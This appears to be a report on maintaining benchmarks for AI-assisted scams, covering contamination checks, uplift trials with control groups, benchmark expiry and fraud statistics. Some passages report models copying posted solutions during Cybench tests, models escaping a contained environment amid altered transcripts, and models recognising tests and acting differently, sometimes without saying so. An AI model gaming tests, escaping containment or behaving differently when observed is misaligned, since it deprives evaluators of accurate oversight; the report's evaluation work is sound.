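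A private twin set is the most informative check. The best way to make one is to write items in pairs and randomly choose which of each pair to publish, which should make the two sets about equally hard. Researchers can also build a twin set after the original test is published. The blog post *The benchmark leak* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes Retro-Holdouts, a project that did this for TruthfulQA, a public test of whether models answer truthfully. Across twenty models, scores on the public version were inflated by up to 16 percentage points.

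Rewording test items takes less work than writing new ones, but small changes can alter what a request means. If the new version of a scam request is less openly criminal, a model may refuse it less often for that reason alone. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the kinds of change before scoring, then reporting results for both the original and reworded items, with margins of error. In scam requests, the safest details to change are names, amounts and companies.

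A marker string is a random sequence of characters that the benchmark's makers put in every file. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any files that contain it. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it was almost certainly trained on at least one of those files. A model that can't complete it may still have been trained on the test items, because people who copy a benchmark often copy only the questions, without the string.

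### Separating exposure from difficulty

A score gap between public prompts and their private twins could also mean that one set is harder. Testing an earlier model, trained before the prompts were published, helps rule this out. In this invented example, evaluators test both models on both sets.

| Share of requests refused | Public prompts | Private twins | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 72% | 70% | 2 points |
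| Newer model | 95% | 70% | 25 points |

The earlier model can't have learned the public prompts, so its 2-point gap reflects a slight difference between the sets. Subtracting those 2 points from the newer model's gap leaves about 23 points attributable to exposure. The public results alone make the newer model look much safer, but both models refuse the same share of unfamiliar requests.

This calculation assumes that neither model has seen the private twins and that the earlier model has not seen the public prompts. It also assumes that the difference in difficulty between the public and private sets is the same for both models. This last assumption could fail if the newer model were better at spotting a kind of fraud that is more common in the public set.

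Learning the public prompts may also have made the newer model refuse more of the twins. If so, the full effect of exposure is larger than 23 points, although the part that carries over to unfamiliar requests is a real improvement in safety.

The estimate also needs many prompts because it combines four refusal rates. The margin of error is about 16 percentage points with 100 prompts in each set, and about 8 with 400. Even a precise estimate would not show that the developer deliberately trained on the prompts.

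### Contamination in safety and cyber tests

Published safety tests rarely include all four results. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten classifiers that screen requests to AI models. Qwen3Guard-8B judged 91.0% of prompts from public collections correctly but only 33.8% of newly written ones. Another classifier, from IBM, did only 6.5 percentage points worse on the new prompts.

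Young suggests that the classifiers' training data may have included the public prompts. That is plausible, but the new prompts were not matched to the public ones, and many were deliberately less obvious. The 57-point drop therefore combines any effect of exposure with the effect of harder prompts. Testing a version of each classifier that predates the public collections would help to separate the two.

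The evidence is more direct when a model finds answers during a test, because the transcript shows the search. In late 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old transcripts for cheating on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions. It found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge with a solution posted online, and one in which o3 did. CAISI had also accidentally left a solution in a configuration file, where models found it.

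Copying a walkthrough from the web during a test is no evidence that a model could help with a real attack. Real attackers can search the web too, but nobody has posted a walkthrough for the system they want to break into. The four cases CAISI found are too few to distort Cybench scores much, but it may have missed some, because it searched with an AI tool and people checked only what the tool flagged.

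*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of leaked answers on ordinary question sets, using three search agents from the company Perplexity. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, the agents found a copy of the test with its answers for about 3% of questions. When the researchers blocked the site hosting the copies, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the leak raised the overall score by only about half a point.

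Restricting searches to pages from before the test's release also lowered scores on two of the three question sets, which suggests that some answers came from other sites. The date filter was imperfect and may also have removed legitimate sources.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found more leakage in medical questions, which exam-preparation sites copy widely. Nearly a quarter of the questions in one older set had retrievable answers. The agent got 97.5% of questions right when it found the answer, compared with 84.4% when it found only pages related to the benchmark.

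Wang and colleagues estimate that overall scores were inflated by at most 4%, but not all of that is clearly due to leaks. On one set of 149 hard questions, the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on questions where its searches turned up no page related to the benchmark. It found explicit answers to only three of the 149, which could have raised its score by at most 2 points. The agent may have scored lower on the questions without such pages because they were harder.

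A scam benchmark usually has no answer key, but a model could still find and copy a high-scoring reply that researchers had published as an example. Researchers should therefore block known copies of the benchmark and save every search. They should also record network traffic from a system outside the test environment, because a log that the model can edit is poor evidence that it didn't cheat. In the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, models got out of the environment meant to contain them, and Angulo and colleagues cite an investigation that found altered transcripts.

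### When a model recognises a test

A model may recognise even a new item as a test, because real scammers rarely write the tidy, self-contained requests that benchmarks use. A private twin set doesn't reveal this problem because both sets look equally artificial. In the worked example, the 70% refusal rate on private twins could therefore overestimate how often the model refuses real requests.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 open models and found that 24 could tell tests from real use better than chance. The best scored 0.714, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues) looked at internal signals in 15 models and found that larger models distinguished tests from real use more clearly. The models fraudsters use in 2026 may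 therefore be better at this than most of those in either study.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. When Nayan and colleagues presented requests as hypothetical, outright refusals fell by 5.8 points. They also compared framings on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Of 140 comparisons, 21 showed a significant difference, and the largest was a 30-point rise in compliance. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about seven significant results. But a hypothetical request may seem less harmful, so the fall in refusals isn't necessarily due to a model recognising a test.

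Other researchers check whether models mention being tested in their written reasoning. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link such remarks with more refusals and higher safety scores. The link could arise because blatantly harmful requests both look like tests and draw refusals. But the paper also cites experiments in which altering a model's internal signals of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation group Apollo Research, describes similar results in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* but says questions about causality remain. Recognizing a test probably affects some safety scores, but there is no reliable estimate of how much.

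Counting these remarks may also become less useful. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, models are shifting towards recognising tests without mentioning it. *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, an article on the news site The Decoder, reports a proposal to publish test awareness as a separate measure. A single number would probably mislead, because Nayan and colleagues found that different measures of test awareness were mostly unrelated.

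A better option for developers is to compare refusal rates on the benchmark with refusal rates for real scam requests in their own records. If a model refuses 70% of test requests but only 50% of similar real ones, the benchmark overstates its safety, whatever the reason. Outside researchers rarely have those records, but they can model their test requests on real ones that developers have described in misuse reports.

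### Who should hold the test items

Keeping test items secret protects a benchmark but also makes it harder to trust. People outside the team can't check whether the items resemble real scams or whether the grading is fair. A developer with its own hidden test could also choose items that its model handles well.

Keeping test items private doesn't fully protect them. To test a model that runs on a developer's servers, researchers have to send it the prompts, so they need the developer to agree not to keep the prompts or train on them. Sharing items only with approved users is also risky because, as Han and colleagues point out, anyone with access to a restricted dataset can upload a public copy.

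Third-party custody is a reasonable compromise. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, recommends that developers leave sensitive details out of public reports but give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. The standard still asks developers to publish the number of items and at least one example. The statement is useful only if the body has enough expertise to judge the items and enough independence to criticise them.

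CAISI uses partial release for one of its cyber tests, which combines public and private tasks. Outsiders can inspect the public tasks, and comparing scores on the two sets helps show whether a model has already seen the public ones. This comparison works best if the test's makers split a single pool of tasks at random. If they publish the easy tasks and keep the hard ones private, a gap in scores is weak evidence of exposure.

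Researchers can also publish items once they finish using them, which lets others check old scores without spoiling future tests. Most scam requests are harmless enough to publish, but the models' best replies often aren't, so an independent body should keep those.

For a scam benchmark, the best arrangement combines these methods. The makers could publish a random fifth of the items, leave the rest with an independent body, and release each batch after its last use. Each score should come with a note on which kinds of contamination the researchers controlled. Angulo and colleagues offer a form for this that accepts "unknown", often the only honest answer about a closed model's training data. Of the 38 benchmark papers and evaluation reports they reviewed, only 5% fully addressed direct contamination, and none addressed all five types. The two people who coded the documents often disagreed,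 so the percentages are approximate.

### When control participants use AI

Keeping AI away from a control group is harder than keeping a drug away from patients. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that patients in a drug trial's control group probably couldn't get the drug, whereas anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot. McCaslin and colleagues note that participants may use AI "after hours", and that bonuses for good results give them a reason to. They may also get AI advice from someone in the group with AI access.

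This usually shrinks the measured uplift. Suppose 20% of scam attempts succeed with AI and 8% without it, a true uplift of 12 points. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses AI and gains the same 12 points, the control group's success rate rises to 11%:

8% + (0.25 × 12) = 11%

The measured uplift is then 9 points, a quarter below the true value. The study would also need about 250 people per group, instead of 130, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

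The loss depends on which AI the control group uses. If a weaker model adds only 6 points, the control group succeeds 9.5% of the time and the measured uplift is 10.5 points. If the control group secretly uses a much better model than the one under test, the measured uplift could be negative. And when AI makes people perform worse, contamination hides that harm.

If researchers know what share of each group used AI, they can correct the measured difference between the groups by dividing it by the difference in those shares. Here, everyone in the AI group and a quarter of the control group used it, so the correction is 9 ÷ 0.75, which gives the original 12 points. If only 80% of the AI group had used it, the measured difference would have been 6.6 points, and dividing by 0.55 (0.80 − 0.25) would again give 12. The correction assumes that being put in the AI group affects results only through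 the use of AI, and that the control group's AI is as helpful as the model under test. Strictly, the corrected figure is the effect on people who would use AI if the study gave it to them but not otherwise.

Excluding control participants who use AI against the rules can bias the estimated uplift. Suppose a quarter of the control group cheats, and these are the weakest participants. They would succeed 2% of the time without AI, while the rest succeed 10% of the time, so the whole group would average 8%. If the AI group succeeds 20% of the time, the true uplift is 12 percentage points. Excluding the cheaters lowers the estimate to 10 points, because the AI group still includes its share of weak participants.

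Some of the practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed favour removing participants who break the rules. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead recommends first analysing everyone in their assigned group, then using an estimate corrected for violations as a check. This is the better default because the uncorrected figure keeps the benefit of random assignment, and readers can see how much the correction changes it.

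### AI answers in ordinary search

Unintentional AI use is the hardest to prevent, because participants who follow every rule may still get help from the AI-written answers in ordinary search results. McCaslin and colleagues warn that this makes a control group less "clean" and suggest keeping participants off certain search engines or websites. Zhang and colleagues hid these answers, but that is only a partial remedy because no search setting can remove AI-written text from the web pages themselves.

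The correction for cheating doesn't work here because everyone in the control group gets some help from AI, so researchers can't recover the lost uplift by asking who used it. Suppose the summaries give the control group a third of the model's benefit, or 4 points. Its success rate then rises from 8% to 12%, and the measured uplift falls from 12 points to 8.

Evaluators could measure how much AI-generated search summaries help the control group by randomly giving half of its members a search page without summaries and comparing the two halves' results. Whether that help counts as contamination depends on the baseline. Control participants should have the summaries if the baseline is today's tools, but not if it is the tools of 2021.

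### Keeping the control group away from AI

The practitioners suggested to Paskov and colleagues that researchers block AI sites on the network, hand out restricted Chromebooks, and monitor the control group. They also suggested scheduling the two groups at different times or recruiting from scattered places, so that participants have less chance to share advice.

A participant working at home on a restricted laptop can still get around the restrictions by using a phone. Direct supervision prevents this, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* shows that it is feasible on a small scale. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory kept ten volunteers apart and watched them work through a task designed to take about three days. The control group could use the internet but not AI.

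The control group had outside help because an expert advised anyone who got stuck. The researchers acknowledge that the group's results are not a reliable guide to how hard the task was. Human advice can shrink measured uplift just as secret AI use does, so supervisors need clear rules about when to step in.

A trial on the scale of Active Site's would require watching 153 people for eight weeks, which few teams could do. Paskov and colleagues describe a trade-off in which making studies longer and more realistic also gives participants more chances to use AI or share advice. Scam studies are easier to supervise than laboratory ones because writing an email takes minutes. For most writing tasks, an afternoon in a supervised room with phones left outside would be enough. Week-long conversations with a target would still need monitored devices.

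Researchers can offer an amnesty period after the study, when control group participants can admit to using AI without penalty. This will find some of the cases that other checks missed. Pay should not depend on the answer, and participants should know this before they respond. Some will still not admit it, so researchers should treat the admitted share as a minimum. If 15% admit to using AI but the estimate from device logs is 25%, researchers should calculate uplift with each figure. Several practitioners thought that good incentives to follow the rules mattered as well as detection. A bonus for completing the study honestly would give participants less reason to cheat than a bonus for the most convincing scam.

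McCaslin and colleagues ask researchers to report both what they did to prevent violations and any notable cases they found. A report that mentions no violations is reassuring only if it also explains how the researchers looked for them.

### Participants' growing skill with AI

Uplift can also change because participants get better at using AI. Suppose a model adds 4 points for people with little AI experience and 12 for experienced users. If 30% of participants are experienced, the average uplift is 6.4 points. If 70% are experienced when researchers repeat the study two years later, it is 9.6 points. The result has risen by half, although the model and its effect on each kind of user are the same.

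Researchers can separate this change from a change in the model by stratifying, which means dividing participants into bands by skill before assigning them to groups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring AI skill beforehand and, in studies with fewer than 500 people, keeping the groups balanced within each band. For a scam study, this could work as follows:

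1. Give everyone the same short practical task with an AI model, unrelated to fraud.
2. Sort people into low, medium and high bands by their results.
3. Within each band, randomly assign half to the AI group and half to the control group.
4. Calculate the uplift in each band, then average the bands using the same weights in every round.

In the example with two kinds of user, keeping the original weights of 70% and 30% would give 6.4 points in both rounds. Researchers should also publish the average for the current mix of users, 9.6 points, because it is the better guide to what the model adds today. A practical task is better than asking people how skilled they are, because someone who uses a chatbot every day may still use it badly.

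McCaslin and colleagues suggest that researchers who train participants to use AI should train both groups, in case the training also teaches something about the subject of the test. This would give the control group practice with tools it must not use, so supervision matters more afterwards. Training should also cover when not to rely on AI, because some participants with access to a model forget that they can search the web too.

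Small studies can balance their groups by skill, but they can't measure precisely how uplift differs between skill bands. According to the guidelines, detecting such a difference takes about four times as many people as detecting the overall effect, so a study that needs 260 people to detect a 12-point uplift would need roughly 1,000 to compare bands. Researchers with fewer participants should report each band's result with its margin of error and avoid claiming that one kind of user gains more than another.

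## Deciding when a benchmark has expired and replacing it

A benchmark will go out of date even if researchers keep its items secret and its control group away from AI. It has expired when new results no longer help anyone make decisions about current models and scams.

### Signs of expiry

Each sign has at least one other possible cause, which researchers should rule out before replacing anything.

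| Sign | How to test it | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all scores are close to 0% or 100% | Count the items that every recent model passes or every one fails | Refusals (low scores) or leaked items (high scores) |
| The frozen reference model's score changes | Re-run the model at every test date with the same settings | Chance, or a change in the grader |
| The control group does better than earlier ones | Compare unaided success rates between rounds | Secret AI use, or more skilled recruits |
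| Open models pass items that researchers chose as hard | Run the strongest unguarded open model every quarter | The model has seen the items |
| Results and recorded fraud move further apart | Compare their direction over at least two years | Changes in how people report fraud |

Large improvements in a model barely change a score that is already near the top of the scale. The odds of success are the number of successes per failure, so a model that succeeds 75% of the time has odds of 3. Tripling a model's odds raises its score from 50% to 75%, but from 97% to only 99%. Researchers need about 55 attempts per model to detect the first change and about 765 to detect the second. A sensible rule for scored answers is to add harder items once the three best released models all score above 90%.

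A score near zero is harder to interpret. If the model scores well without its safeguards, the test still works and the low score reflects refusals. In field tests, low success rates are normal because most people ignore most scams.

The frozen reference model gives the clearest warning because its ability can't change. With 500 attempts at each date, a fall from 30% to 25% could still be chance. If the fall is larger, researchers should look for the cause one step at a time. They can first have the current grader score the model's saved replies to see whether the grader has changed, then send saved messages through today's filters, and finally have the model write new messages.

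A benchmark hasn't necessarily expired when its reference model's score changes, because filters are supposed to improve and the benchmark should detect that. But old scores become misleading once the reference model's score has moved by more than the difference that would change a decision. If a developer would act on a 6-point difference and the reference model's score has fallen by 12 points, the developer shouldn't compare a new score directly with an old one.

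A rise in the control group's success rate matters most when the baseline is fixed. Suppose participants limited to the tools of 2021 succeed 4% of the time in one round and 7% two years later, against the same defences. Their tools can't have improved, but the participants may have learned from chatbots how to write a persuasive message. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that comparison is very difficult even when a study is repeated with the same people after six months, partly because they will be more familiar with language models.

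When an open model passes half of the items that researchers chose as hard, a developer can no longer use those items to argue that withholding its own model protects the public. Before retiring the items, researchers should test the open model on a private set of equivalent items, to check whether it passed the originals only because it had seen them in training. Items that it passes without having seen them can still help measure uplift over a fixed baseline.

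### Recorded fraud as an outside check

Fraud statistics are a useful check on a benchmark because its developers don't control them. If live tests show scams succeeding less and less often while victims report larger losses every year, the tests may be missing something. The best test result to compare with recorded fraud is the success rate of attackers using today's tools, because the uplift from any one model can fall while total fraud rises.

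Reported losses from internet crime and fraud in the United States rose sharply in 2025. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts losses reported to its Internet Crime Complaint Center at $20.9 billion, up 26% from 2024. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) received 3 million fraud reports with losses of $15.9 billion, up from 2.6 million reports and just over $12 billion the year before. The two totals may overlap, because the FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

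Two British fraud counts moved in opposite directions in the first half of 2026. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the National Fraud Database, run by the fraud-prevention body Cifas, received more than 220,000 cases, a record for the first half of a year. For the same six months, BriefTea's *UK fraud losses reach £659.5m in six months, up 8%* reports that the case count from UK Finance, the banking trade body, fell from 2.07 million to 1.78 million. The two bodies count different things. UK Finance (2026) counts each defrauded card or account, while identity fraud and account takeovers drove the increase at Cifas.

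Both countries also count fraud that victims connect with AI. The FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. The City of London Police, the UK's lead force for fraud, received 956 reports in the 2025–26 financial year in which victims identified AI as a factor, up from 193 the year before. Losses in these reports rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million.

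These counts depend on what victims notice. The share of complaints to the FBI that mention AI varies greatly by type of crime.

| Type of crime | All complaints in 2025 | Complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Romance and similar scams | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |

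The shares are rough because the FBI's breakdown by type accounts for only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints, but the pattern makes sense. Investment scammers often use fake videos of celebrities, which victims may later recognise as AI. An AI-written email looks like any other email, so its victims have little reason to mention AI. The 2.7% for romance scams probably far understates AI use, since *Love, Lies, and Language Models* found that the organisations behind such scams already use language models widely. The FBI also says many victims don't realise how much AI may be involved.

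The count can also include fraud in which scammers used no AI. The FBI applies the label to any complaint that contains a reference to AI, so a fake investment in an AI company could count even if a person wrote every message. Even a perfect count of AI-assisted fraud wouldn't measure the uplift from one model, because victims seldom know which model a scammer used.

### Why fraud figures can't settle the matter

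According to *Fraud Incidents in England and Wales Surge 31% to 4.2 Million*, victims report only one in eight frauds to the police or Action Fraud, then the national reporting service. If that share rose from 12.5% to 15% and the number of frauds stayed the same, recorded fraud would increase by a fifth.

Surveys avoid this problem by asking a sample of the public about their experiences. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) used one to estimate that there were 4.2 million frauds in England and Wales in the year to March 2025, up 31%. But the ONS puts the survey's preliminary response rate for the following year at only 48%, and people who decline may have different experiences. Respondents also can't report AI they didn't notice.

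Estimates that correct for under-reporting don't help much in measuring AI-enabled fraud. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) summarises a Consumer Federation of America report that puts 2025 losses at $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud. Both figures are about 7.1 times what the FBI recorded, so the Federation seems to have multiplied the FBI's figures by a single factor. That would account for victims who reported nothing, but not for those who reported a loss without realising that AI was involved.

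Fraud figures also come out too late for a benchmark used in release decisions. Reports of investment fraud rose by 31% in 2025, and Police Professional's *Rising cost of investment fraud revealed* (2026) attributes this partly to when victims realise what has happened. A scam that begins in November 2026 may not be reported to the FBI until 2027, and the FBI will probably publish its figures for that year in 2028.

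Changes in categories and reporting systems can look like changes in crime. The FBI didn't record mentions of AI in 2023 or 2024, so its 2025 count has no earlier figure for comparison. In Britain, Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud in December 2025, according to the City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026), so the fivefold rise in reports that mention AI spans two reporting systems. Phishing complaints to the FBI from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 23,252 in 2024, an increase so steep that it probably has a lot to do with how people filed complaints or how the FBI classified them.

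A better check is to compare types of fraud that persuasive writing should affect differently. FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* (2026) reports that losses from payments that scammers persuaded victims to make rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million, while losses from payments that victims didn't authorise fell by 5%, to £703.4 million. More convincing scam messages would produce this pattern, but so could better card security, or new reimbursement rules that give scam victims more reason to report their losses. A pattern like this should prompt a review of any benchmark that shows scams losing effectiveness, but it isn't strong enough evidence to reject the benchmark.

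### Linking an old version to a new one

When researchers replace a benchmark, people will want to compare new scores with old ones. If the old version still works, researchers can run each new model on both. If the old version depended on filters or public attitudes that have since changed, they have to estimate what a new model would have scored on it instead, using the frozen reference model as a link.

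Suppose the reference model scored 30% on the old version and scores 18% on the new one, which is harder. A new model scores 27% on the new version. To put that score on the old scale, researchers can use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. For a success rate p:

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

| | Score | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, old version | 30% | 0.429 | −0.847 |
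| Reference model, new version | 18% | 0.220 | −1.516 |
| New model, new version | 27% | 0.370 | −0.995 |
| New model, old version (estimate) | 42% | 0.722 | −0.326 |

The reference model's log-odds are 0.669 higher on the old version than on the new one. Adding 0.669 to the new model's −0.995 gives −0.326, which corresponds to a score of about 42%.

Simpler methods give different answers. The reference model lost 12 percentage points, and adding 12 points to the new model's score gives 39%. The reference model's old score was 1.67 times its new one, and multiplying the new model's score by 1.67 gives 45%. Both methods can give impossible scores near the top of the scale. For a model that scored 95% on the new version, they would give 107% and 158%, while the log-odds method gives 97%.

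The 42% is much less certain than the scores behind it. If each of the three scores came from 200 independent attempts, the 95% range would run from about 29% to 56%. With 2,000 attempts each, it would be about 38% to 46%. Linking several versions in a row adds error at each link, so four links have roughly twice the margin of error of one.

### Testing the link with anchor items

The calculation assumes that the new version is harder by the same amount, in log-odds, for both models. This could easily be wrong. If the new version contains more long conversations and the new model is especially good at those, its score will fall by less than the reference model's, and the 42% will be too high.

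Anchor items, which are the same in both versions, let researchers test the assumption. In this example, the defences are unchanged and only the other items are harder. Researchers run both models on the anchors and the new items, then compare the models' odds.

| | Reference model | New model | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items | 18% | 27% | 1.7 |
| Anchors, if the assumption holds | 30% | 42% | 1.7 |
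| Anchors, if it fails | 30% | 55% | 2.9 |

In the last row, the new model has a bigger advantage on the old items than on the new ones. If the anchors are typical of the old items, its score on the old version would probably have been closer to 55% than 42%. Alternatively, the new model may have seen the anchors before, which a private twin set can help reveal.

A few dozen anchors are too few for this test. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between ratios of 1.7 and 2.9, each model needs about 590 attempts at each type of item. Repeating one item many times is a poor substitute for using different items, since that item may be unusually easy or hard for the models. Researchers should also drop dated anchors, using a rule they wrote before seeing the scores.

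Anchors can't show whether a new filter affects one model more than the other, because both are now tested with the new filter. Finding out requires testing the old and new models each with both the old and new defences.

Researchers should link success rates between the two versions before calculating uplift. Suppose attackers without the model succeed 12% of the time on the old version and 6.5% on the new one, which is the same shift in log-odds. The new model's uplift is then about 20 points on the new version and 30 on the old scale. It would exceed a 25-point threshold only on the old scale, so researchers have to recalculate any threshold when they change the test.

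The reference model will eventually need replacing too. If it succeeds only 1% of the time, even a large change in the test will hardly move its score. Researchers should choose its successor before then and run both models for at least one full round.

### A maintenance schedule

How often researchers repeat each part should depend on how fast it changes and what it costs. Fixed requests take hours to run, but a study of people can't be repeated without recruiting new participants, as one of Paskov's interviewees pointed out. For a scam benchmark, a reasonable schedule would be:

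| When | What to run |
|---|---|
| Every model release | The fixed requests on the new model, with and without safeguards, and on the frozen reference model |
| Every quarter | The hard items on the strongest open model; reference scams and honest mail through current filters; saved replies through the grader; a batch of new items |
| Every second quarter | A live test that includes the reference model |
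| Every year | New control groups for the fixed and current baselines; a field test with fresh participants, in the same month each time; a comparison with recorded fraud; a decision on whether to replace the version |

Some events should prompt a review within weeks:

- Someone publishes an open model that matches the best closed model on the hard items.
- A major mail provider announces a new kind of filtering, or the share of reference scams that get through changes by more than 10 percentage points.
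- A developer changes the safeguards on a tested model or withdraws the version that researchers used.
- Test items appear online.
- The company behind the grading model announces its shutdown.
- Banks report a common type of scam that the benchmark doesn't include.

A review doesn't have to produce a new version of the benchmark. If a developer has changed only its safeguards, for example, researchers can retest the model with the new safeguards and leave everything else unchanged.

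### What each published score should state

McCaslin and colleagues already ask for several of the details that readers need, in a standard written for chemical and biological tests. These include the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs and a human baseline or other comparison. Their checklist doesn't require an expiry date, although it does ask for predictions about performance in the near future. A scam benchmark also has to describe the defences. A complete entry could look like this:

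| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Test dates | November 2–13, 2026 |
| Model version | The dated version, with its system instructions and classifiers |
| Safeguards | On, with a separate score for the model without them |
| Defences | Two named mail filters on default settings; adults with no phishing training in the past year |
| Baseline | The listed tools that scammers used in 2026, with a second figure for the tools of 2021 |
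| Effort budget | 500 messages from five accounts over two weeks |
| Not current after | May 13, 2027, or an early review if that comes first |

Researchers can decide how long a score counts as current by looking at how fast the reference model's score has moved. Suppose it fell from 30% to 18% over a year, or about one point a month. If a 6-point error would change a decision, the score should count as current for six months. Drift is rarely that steady, so no score should count as current for more than a year, even if the reference model's score has barely moved. For a new benchmark, which has no history, six months is a cautious starting point.

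An expired score is still a valid record of what happened in the test. People can keep citing it in the past tense, as long as they include the test date and don't use it as evidence about today's models.

### Whether revision lets evaluators choose the answer

Critics of frequent revision can point out that it makes trends harder to measure, since a linked estimate is less precise than a repeat of the same test. They can also argue that it lets evaluators choose the result. A developer whose model looked dangerous could declare the benchmark out of date and switch to a version that made the model look safer. The choice of linking method alone would let it report 39%, 42% or 45% in the earlier example.

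There is good reason for the second concern. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence from the social and behavioural sciences that only about a third of reanalyses closely match the original results. Researchers can therefore reach different numbers without intending to mislead. McCaslin and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI changed a biology test from multiple-choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but scores on the two versions aren't comparable, and outsiders can't account for such a change unless the developer documents it.

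Before each year's tests, the benchmark's makers should publish the limit for each sign of expiry, the method for linking old and new scores, and the rule for dropping anchors. Only results from released models and the frozen reference model should be able to trigger a new version, so that a developer can't escape a bad result by blaming the test. If the old version still works, researchers should run it alongside the new one for at least one round and publish both sets of scores.

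Fixed rules also have weaknesses. Evaluators can set lenient limits at the start, though everyone can see them. The rules also can't cover every new kind of fraud, so the benchmark's makers need a way to override them. An outside body should approve any override in writing before anyone has seen how the next model scores on the revised test.

Replacing a benchmark makes trends less precise, but keeping an expired one doesn't avoid the problem, because if every model scores 100%, the scores no longer show a trend. Revising once a year, with early changes only for the listed events, keeps the number of links between versions small. Researchers should also ask for stronger evidence when an apparent change in uplift coincides with a new version. The same guidelines use a significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, instead of the usual 5%, and the 0.5% level would be a sensible standard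 here.

The comparison with recorded fraud needs fixed rules too. One practitioner suggested to Paskov and colleagues that researchers register their expectations about a study's real-world implications before it starts. A benchmark team could name in advance the fraud series it will use and the change that would prompt a review. Otherwise, someone could cite the Cifas case count to show that British fraud was rising in early 2026, or UK Finance's to show the opposite.
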